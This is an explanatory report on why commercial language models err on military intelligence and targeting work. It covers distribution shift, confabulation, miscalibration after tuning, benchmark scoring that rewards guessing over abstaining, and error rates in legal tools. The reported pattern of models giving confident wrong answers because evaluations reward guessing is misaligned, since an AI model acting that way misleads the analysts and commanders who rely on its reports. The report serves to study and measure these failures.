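# How commercially trained language models fail on military data and missions

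## Why military data differs from what commercial models learned

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI train their models mostly on public writing, then tune them for consumers and office workers. Armed forces now use the same models, or versions adapted for government, on intelligence reports, operational plans and lists of possible targets. Much of this material differs greatly from text on the public web. When the input is unfamiliar, a model may make claims that no source supports, misread a document, or give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one.

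### How developers build a commercial model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Because this is an average, errors on a kind of text that makes up a tiny share of the collection barely raise it, so that text has very little influence on the trained model.

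Post-training then turns a model that completes text into an assistant. Developers train the model first on examples of good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. For commercial products, these examples lean towards what customers ask for, such as emails, summaries, code, homework and travel plans.

Companies seldom publish the proportions, but Park, In and colleagues (2026) reported theirs in *SALUTE*, which describes building a defence model through the same stages. They gathered 8,119 open-access US defence publications, about 126 million tokens, and filtered them to 107 million. They trained an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on that text, then tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from military manuals and news. In the first round of tuning they added 939,000 general examples to preserve the model's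 ordinary abilities. The preference stage combined 19,000 defence examples with 273,000 general ones, so even a model built for defence learned how to answer largely from civilian material.

The defence text came from public manuals, official news and press releases. Commercial developers face the same limit, because secrecy law keeps most working military documents off the web. Armies send many of their messages in fixed formats, which separate fields with slashes and write dates and times as strings such as 071430ZOCT26 (14:30 Greenwich time on 7 October 2026). Manuals explain some of these formats, but the filled-in messages rarely become public. Units also coin their own names for roads, hills and equipment, and stop using them when they rotate home. Intercepted conversations are fragmentary, and the speakers leave out the context they share. A target record is a terse database entry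 with an identification number, location, function and date of last review.

Some kinds of military data are scarce in the training data rather than absent. For example, WikiLeaks put tens of thousands of real field reports online in 2010 when it published the Afghanistan war logs. But militaries hesitate to show secret material to a vendor's model at all. Researchers in a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information, according to the Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that would run entirely inside military networks.

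### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. The training data follows a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is an input, such as a message, and y is the right answer about it, such as what the message reports. A military user's data may follow a different distribution, with different inputs, a different mix of answers, or a different rule connecting the two.

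An unfamiliar message format causes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct reading of each message, P(y | x), stays the same. Current models probably cope with the common American formats, since manuals and forums explain them. A format with no public description is harder. A model could swap the number of vehicles seen with the number destroyed, and the resulting sentence would still sound plausible.

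Decoys can cause what statisticians call label shift, in which the proportion of each kind of object, P(y), changes but each kind still looks the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain description fits 90% of real missile launchers and 60% of decoys. If 5% of the apparent launchers in the training data are decoys, an object that fits the description is real with probability 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.030), or about 97%. If the enemy builds enough decoys to make up half of the apparent launchers in the field, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A model that still assumes the training proportions will be overconfident, putting the probability at 97% even if it reads the description correctly.

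Code words change what a message means, so P(y | x) changes. This is called concept shift. If a battalion agrees on Monday that "bread" means artillery shells, a request for forty loaves by nightfall becomes a request for shells, but nothing in the sentence indicates this. Because the words and grammar are ordinary, a test that looks only for unusual input would not flag the message.

The remedies differ too. For a message in an unfamiliar format, adding a page that describes the format to the model's prompt may be enough. Dealing with decoys requires current information about how common they are. Interpreting a code word requires either someone who knows the code or enough other message traffic to infer it.

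### Why outsiders cannot draw the boundary

Identifying exactly which documents are out-of-distribution for a model requires its training data, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish. Government buyers are not much better informed. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing the trade outlet DefenseScoop, reports that the Pentagon issued templates in October 2026 for obtaining information from model vendors, with the caveat that what a contractor can supply depends on its place in the supply chain and its ties to the developer. The templates are meant to enforce rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, not to document what a model was trained on.

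Researchers who can download a model still may not know what text it was trained on. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3, meaning its internal numbers, but not its training text. Park and colleagues kept the 1,200 passages behind their test questions out of their own training runs, but they could not remove any that Alibaba had already used.

An outsider can infer whether a model trained on a document from where that document has been available. Doctrine, a military's official published guidance on how it plans and fights, sits on public websites, and web-scale training sets very likely include most of it. It is still a small share of the training data. The whole collection that Park and colleagues gathered comes to about one part in 80,000 of a ten-trillion-token pretraining set, a plausible size for a recent model. Staff write the orders, intercepts and target lists of a particular operation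 on closed networks, often after the training cutoff (the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing), so barring a leak, the training data doesn't include them. A buyer who hears a model explain the targeting process fluently has therefore learned that it absorbed the manual, but has to test it on recent message traffic to find out how it would handle such traffic.

Militaries try to close the gap with retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents when the model is used and places them in the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, described the department's chatbot portal as this kind of tool, one that brings models to existing data. His office's data work spans 800 sources. Retrieval can supply a missing fact,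 but it doesn't train the model on the jargon or layout of the document that contains it. An official from the Defense Logistics Agency also told the same audience that inconsistent practices had made his agency's data hard to share and use.

### Confabulation, omission, abstention and refusal

Suppose an analyst gives a model a short intercept and asks which unit will cross the river and when. The speakers mention a crossing on Thursday, but one doubts the date and neither names a unit.

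If the model answers that the 4th Brigade will cross, that is a confabulation, or hallucination, which is a fluent statement that neither the facts nor the supplied sources support. If it answers that the speakers expect a crossing on Thursday, the answer is true to the intercept but leaves out the doubt about the date. This is an omission, which means that the answer lacks a needed fact or judgment even though its sentences may all be true. Omissions are harder to catch because a checker who compares each sentence with the source will find nothing wrong.

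The model might also reply that the conversation does not identify the unit. This is abstention, declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, and it is the right response to the question about the unit. Or the model might decline because the question seems to involve planning an attack. This is refusal, declining to answer because the model treats the request as unsafe or forbidden. The analyst gets no unit name in either case, but better evidence would resolve only the abstention.

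Faulty answers can look sound. For preference training, Park and colleagues had a model write deliberately inferior answers to defence questions. They asked for fluent text with realistic defects: incompleteness, overgeneralisation, weak grounding in the source, and subtle confusion of military terms. An officer reading quickly could miss any of these defects.

### From collection to strike

Intelligence work and targeting form a sequence of steps, though in practice staff constantly return to earlier ones. The table lists the steps in their usual order and shows where staff can use a language model.

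| Step | What people do | Where a language model can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gather signals, images, documents and human reports | Sorts incoming text; separate speech software transcribes audio |
| Translate | Turn foreign speech and writing into the analyst's language | Drafts the translation |
| Locate | Tie an event or object to a place and time | Pulls place names, coordinates and times out of text |
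| Combine | Set reports from different sources side by side | Searches, matches names, summarises |
| Assess | Judge what the evidence means and how sure to be | Drafts judgments and rival explanations |
| Report | Write up the result for a commander | Drafts and formats the report |
| Nominate | Propose a target and justify it | Drafts the justification, ranks candidates |
| Vet | Check the intelligence, the law and the commander's orders | Looks up records and rules |
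| Strike | Approve and carry out the attack | Usually no direct role; earlier text has shaped the decision |

Published accounts describe such models, or AI tools that may include them, at several of these steps. For the reporting step, a Pentagon task force built an agent (a model set up to carry out a task through several actions) that officials guarding the football World Cup used for spot reports, the brief messages that announce an event. The task force's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but no error rate accompanies that figure.

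The main American example at the nomination step is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the US military, which combines intelligence sources and supports targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It is unclear from this account how much of the work was done by Claude and how much by other parts of Maven.

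An early error becomes harder to see as it moves along the chain. The translator knows that a word was barely audible, but the analyst who combines six translations sees a clean sentence, and the commander sees one line in a summary. A false report can pass through many stages this way. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, citing CNN, describes such a case, in which a chatbot-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo set off a boarding operation.

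Maven also uses an older kind of AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, it draws on computer vision and object detection from drone video, along with satellite imagery, troop records and supply data. An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list, usually with a score. It can mislabel a bus as a missile launcher, but it cannot invent a witness as a language model can. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the narrow systems the Pentagon has fielded for years do one task and stay fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment is no longer enough. Distribution shift affects both kinds of AI. New camouflage can defeat a classifier much as a new code word defeats a language model.

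The line between image classifiers and language models has blurred, since many commercial models now accept images as well as text. The distinction still matters for assigning blame. If a classifier mislabels a vehicle and a language model repeats the label in a well-written paragraph, the original error is the classifier's. Other errors start in databases, and the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises that possibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school had once stood inside a military compound. Calling such an event an AI failure doesn't identify which component failed, or whether a person did.

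### Who uses these models now

The United States has the best-documented deployments. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials credit Maven with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Both figures describe the whole platform. Under a licence that took effect on October 1, 2026, every Marine Corps command can obtain accounts; the earlier licence covered only specified commands on one classified network. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters, reports that NATO bought Maven for its European command in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces.

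The Pentagon has changed the models in Maven since the Iran campaign began, moving to other suppliers after a dispute over Anthropic's contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael presented the use of several vendors as a strength, and it may be one for supply, but reliability results from the spring describe a model that Maven no longer uses.

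GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, opened in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data and that the military edition of ChatGPT supports document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration. Filling in a travel form on GenAI.mil is much closer than reading intercepts to the office work vendors tune their products for, so good results on the portal are weak evidence about intelligence work, even with the same underlying model.

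Israeli officers have described similar tasks. Army AI researchers build tools that summarise long documents and flight debriefings and sort audio from the field, according to Ynetnews' *Meet the IDF's new AI researchers reshaping military intelligence and operations*. Al Jazeera's *أسرار "السحابة العسكرية" التي تقود عدوان إسرائيل على لبنان وإيران*, an article openly hostile to Israel, cites the newspaper Haaretz as reporting that a central military system transcribes radio communications and helps to plan strikes. The army has since set up a unit, Alumot, to bring AI to troops in the field, according to JNS's *IDF establishes AI unit to preserve information advantage on the battlefield*. These accounts describe tasks more than models, and it is unclear how much of the work commercial language models do.

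Most of the evidence on China comes from procurement records, which show what the military sought to buy. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that drew on these records. One notice specified the commercial model DeepSeek for a cyber training range, and another sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Georgetown University researchers read thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found requests for drone swarms, ship tracking, target recognition and decision support, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Much of this requires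 image recognition and control software, so it is poor evidence of how widely Chinese forces use language models.

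## Why models guess, and how to measure whether their confidence is right

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model asked which brigade will cross a river can fail in the same way. The paper, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such answers to both stages of training. Pretraining leaves a model unable to separate some false statements from true ones, and later training and testing reward it for guessing anyway.

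### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can learn spelling because every page follows the same rules. No rule connects a battalion to the name of its commander, so a model can reliably give the name only if its training data or its prompt contains it. The same is true of call signs and the names soldiers give to hills. The number of tanks in a standard company is easier to learn, since published tables specify it and many texts repeat it.

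Kalai and colleagues get their result by comparing writing statements with sorting them into true and false. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of a sorter built from the same model. If half the statements are true and the sorter has no way to know the facts, it will get about half of them wrong. Nearly every specific answer the model gives about such facts will therefore be false.

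For facts without a pattern they also prove a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of factual statements in the training data, and s is the share of them that answer a question no other statement answers. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues is kept small by pretraining. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

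Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much the data missed. If a sample of a subject consists largely of one-off facts, many more such facts probably exist outside it. Those missing facts will come up in use at a rate of about s, and the model can only guess at them. Even a model that remembers every one-off fact perfectly may therefore still make errors at this rate.

In an invented example, a training set has a million statements about who commands which unit, and 300,000 of them concern a unit mentioned only once, so s is 0.30. With 1,000 possible wrong names per unit, 2/E is 0.002. The third term is about 0.118, and δ might be 0.02. Subtracting these three from s gives 0.16, so the model should name the wrong commander at least 16% of the time. With only 10,000 statements and the same s, the third term alone would be about 0.90, so the bound would fall below zero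 and set no minimum error rate. The formula is more useful for explaining why obscure facts are risky than for predicting the error rate on a narrow military subject.

The bound also assumes that users ask about the same mix of subjects as the training data covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, as it does when intelligence staff ask about obscure units far more often than the web mentions them. They list distribution shift, where prompts differ from the training data, as a separate cause of error. For example, a model that has mostly seen the familiar version of the riddle may answer wrongly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

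### Why guessing survives tuning

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of naming the right brigade therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

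"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 75% sure would average 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points by answering, the same as by abstaining, so it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A military user could set a high threshold for a target nomination and a low one for a lead that an analyst will check.

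There is some evidence that training can reduce guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers on several datasets without a severe loss of performance. A revised version of Kalai's paper, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though few intelligence officers would choose a model that gives so many wrong answers. The comparison also weakens the claim that benchmarks force developers to build models that guess, since OpenAI released a model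 that scored lower on accuracy than its older one.

The theory does not account for every confabulation. Models often invent academic references, even though real references tend to appear in many places, so few of them are one-off facts. The *Nature* version concedes this and suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If hundreds of websites repeat a false claim about a weapon, a model may repeat it too, and counting one-off facts would not predict that error. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that there is also disagreement over what counts as a hallucination.

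Confabulation is avoidable despite the bound, which applies to models before post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that a model can escape the bound by abstaining whenever it lacks the answer. Retrieval helps when it finds the fact, but when the search finds nothing useful, accuracy scoring still favours guessing over abstaining.

### Calibration and its formula

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and adds up the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

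ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives 200 answers at 95% confidence and 150 are correct, its accuracy is 75%, which is 20 points below its confidence. If these are the only answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If the test also includes 300 answers at 60% confidence, of which 180 are correct, that bin has no gap and the ECE falls to 200/500 × 0.20 = 0.08. The overconfident answers are just as dangerous as before. A buyer should therefore ask for the results in each bin, especially the one with the highest confidence, because staff are most likely to act on those answers.

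A model can have a low ECE and still confabulate often. In an example from the *Nature* version of Kalai's paper, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Low stated confidence protects only readers who heed it, and some probably won't because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### What tuning and unfamiliar data do to calibration

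Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, because a model lowers its average error by matching its probabilities to the actual frequencies. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less well afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this partly to human-preference tuning that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

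*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how tuning changed the match between confidence and accuracy in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (internal numbers). Each model answered 22,267 factual questions before and after tuning, and its confidence in an answer was the average probability of the answer's tokens. Mistral-Nemo-12B's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Across the five models, wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common, and they were concentrated among questions about fairly obscure subjects.

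The evidence that confident errors increase after tuning is stronger than the evidence for how much they increase. For Qwen3-8B, one table in the paper shows a 35-fold rise and another shows a tenfold rise. The average token probability can also look high in a long answer made up mostly of predictable words. When the researchers removed chat formatting from three tuned models to test whether it explained the change, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before tuning. Huang and colleagues did not test the much larger commercial models that armed forces buy.

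There is less direct evidence about distribution shift. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked open models, in a fresh conversation, whether their answers were correct, and recorded the probability they gave to "correct". He used labelled questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, to adjust this probability to match how often the answers were right. He then applied the same adjustment to PopQA, whose questions range from famous to obscure subjects. At a 75% threshold, this method scored worse than telling the model it could reply "I abstain".

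This resembles the decoy problem, since a conversion learned on one set of questions carries over that set's success rate. TriviaQA and PopQA are both public sets of plain-English questions, and they differ from each other far less than either differs from intercepts. A buyer therefore needs labelled examples of military traffic to check calibration on it.

### How often leading models guess

The *Nature* version of Kalai's paper tested four leading commercial models in February 2026. The researchers first asked the SimpleQA questions with no instruction about guessing. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The paper reports the share of correct answers and a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The other figures in the table are calculated from these, so rounding may put them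 off by a point or two.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but almost never declined. Out of every hundred questions, it got about 71 right, got about 28 wrong and declined about one. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the fewest correctly and declined about half of the questions it did not get right. These results indicate what a model tends to do when it lacks the answer. They don't predict its error rate when summarizing a supplied report, because SimpleQA consists of hard, obscure questions answered without documents.

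The researchers also told the models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, every model scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A buyer would have to repeat the test on the version a vendor now supplies.

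Instructions to abstain can also raise abstention because of their wording rather than the stakes of a wrong answer. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, but then raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. An officer who adds "say if you are not sure" to a prompt and sees more abstentions should check whether the model is declining the questions it would have got wrong.

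### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The easiest signal to get is stated confidence, where the user asks the model for a percentage. This works with any product, but the model generates the number as it generates any other text, and the research Moon reviews finds that these numbers are generally too high. They are also only loosely connected to whether the model answers. Moon's models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

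Token probabilities come from the model's own calculations, so they cannot be fabricated. But they measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. If a true answer can be phrased many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability, while a false answer in a stock phrase may get a high one. Tuning can inflate the probabilities, as Huang and colleagues found, and some commercial services do not supply them.

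Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers would have caught the birthday error, since a model that guesses anew each time gives varying answers. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In the *Nature* experiment, asking twice removed roughly two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and about a third from Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model had made twice.

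Those repeated errors are hard to catch. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had got wrong with high confidence, and for 68.4% of these errors the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. They also measured how often semantic entropy rated a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one. The rate was 0.78 for the untuned models and 0.51 for the tuned ones, where chance is 0.5. They then tried five remedies that leave the model unchanged, including warning prompts and self-correction. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. Changing the training method cut confident errors by up to 35% in one model, but only a developer can do that.

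A verifier, usually a second model that checks the first, adds protection only if it has knowledge or evidence that the first lacks. A verifier trained on the same websites may share the same false belief. One that has the original intercept can notice that nobody in it mentions the 4th Brigade, but it can't tell that the speakers were lying. Verifiers look better in research than they will in the field, because researchers give them the correct answers. Moon's model grader, which had those answers, matched human labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies. The *Nature* version notes that even with the correct answers, model judges sometimes accept long wrong ones.

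All of these signals can fail at once. If a brigade moved its headquarters after the training cutoff, a model may give the old location in every sample, with high stated confidence and high token probabilities, and a related model may give the same answer. Only a source outside the models, such as a recent report or an analyst who knows the unit, will reveal the error.

### Probability terms in American intelligence

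American intelligence analysts work under Directive 203 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires an analyst who expresses a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
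| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Intelligence agencies tried other ways of expressing doubt before this. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA article. An earlier CIA article reports a survey in which 240 analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible". The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

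The model in the worked example claimed 95% confidence, on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain", but it was right 75% of the time, which warrants only "likely". A commander who reads "almost certain" may accept a risk that he would refuse if he read "likely".

The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how strong the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst with one doubtful intercept might judge a Thursday crossing likely but have low confidence in that judgment. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A model's percentage tends to merge the two, so a reader told "70% confident" can't tell whether the crossing is uncertain or the evidence is poor. MA-Bench, a military test covered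 in the next part of the evidence, also found that models treat unconfirmed reports as fact, so a model may discard doubts about a report before it produces a percentage.

Abstaining is appropriate less often in intelligence analysis than in question answering. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model should abstain when asked for the missing unit name, but when asked whether the enemy will cross, it should give a probability, explain its basis and set out the alternatives.

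Researchers have begun to test how models handle words like "likely". *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) gave language models controlled tasks that used these terms, but it predates today's commercial products. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) examined newer models. A model may understand a term but still use it inaccurately. To test accuracy, a buyer can collect a few hundred past judgments that a model labelled "likely" and count how many came true. If the model uses the term as the directive defines it, the share should fall between 55% and 80%.

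## What error rates in law and medicine predict

Armed forces seldom publish how often a language model gets an intelligence summary or a target file wrong. Law and medicine have longer records of such errors, because anyone can look up a court decision and a doctor can compare a summary with the patient's file. Published error rates in these professions range from about 1% to about 90%, so a buyer who applies one to a military system needs to know what the researchers asked the model and what they counted as an error.

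### General models on American court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, had four models answer questions from memory about 15,000 American federal cases, 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts. The models, all now obsolete, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The 14 tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its holding, the legal rule the decision establishes.

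The researchers checked answers to nine of the tasks against legal databases. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. No database lists the answers to the other five tasks, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses any mistake that a model repeats. For questions about holdings, the minimum was 63%.

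The distribution of errors matters more for military purposes than the totals. Developers trained their models on public court opinions, yet the models did worst on district court decisions, which other writers discuss least. Among Supreme Court cases, errors dropped sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth. The models also made more errors on the oldest and newest cases than on those from the 1950s and 1960s. When asked who wrote an opinion, they named a few justices too often; Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. A model that has to guess which brigade holds a village may likewise pick one that often appears in the news.

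Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that still stands. Most of the models often supplied a year. Llama 2 usually rejected the premise, but often only because it wrongly denied that the case or judge existed. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its expected calibration error was 0.190, compared with 0.057 for PaLM 2, so its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

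### Legal research tools with retrieval

Companies that sell legal databases responded with tools that combine a language model with retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

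Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. GPT-4, which worked without retrieval, hallucinated more often than all three. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and Lexis+ AI to only 18%, so nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

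Many of the false answers linked to real court decisions. The tools sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had ruled, attributed a party's argument to the court, or relied on a decision that a higher court had overturned. Lexis+ AI returned a real case by someone else when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. An intelligence summary can fail in the same ways, and checking that the cited report exists would not catch the errors. The summary might present a source's boast as the analyst's finding or cite a report that a later one corrected.

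### Tests of newer models

These results are more than two years old. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include only cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the reference, so they leave out real cases cited for the wrong point. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

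Model upgrades have also had mixed effects on how often models invent academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the share of invented references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two generations of Anthropic's small Haiku model. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an upgrade will lower the error rate on a particular task.

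Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models respond when the right answer is missing. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and five possible holdings of the case it cited. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the true holding with one from another case, which made a sixth option, "none of these", correct. Six general models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these altered questions. They were mostly small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, picked a holding in 30% of them, but it also declined 26% of the questions that included the true holding. An analyst poses the same kind of question by asking a model to match an intercepted voice to one of five known units when the speaker belongs to a sixth.

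Thai law is a closer match for a thinly covered field than American law, which is among the best-documented subjects on the web. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranked 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions, graded from 0 to 10 by the standard of the Thai bar examination. The best model scored 7.78 when it could search Thai statutes. Without search, only five of the models with downloadable weights could recall any Thai law. Search raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six.

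Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave 13 models the correct section of a statute in the wrong version. The average score fell by 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the rule itself, but did not fall where it had changed only the wording. A planner who gives a model outdated rules of engagement runs a similar risk, and a wrong answer will look sound if it quotes those rules accurately.

### Invented citations in court

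Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By early May 2026, Charlotin listed 1,398. A public tracker that Demir cites had reached 2,203 by October, including 933 in which someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Some of Charlotin's entries for April 2026 name CoCounsel and LexisNexis, products sold to lawyers.

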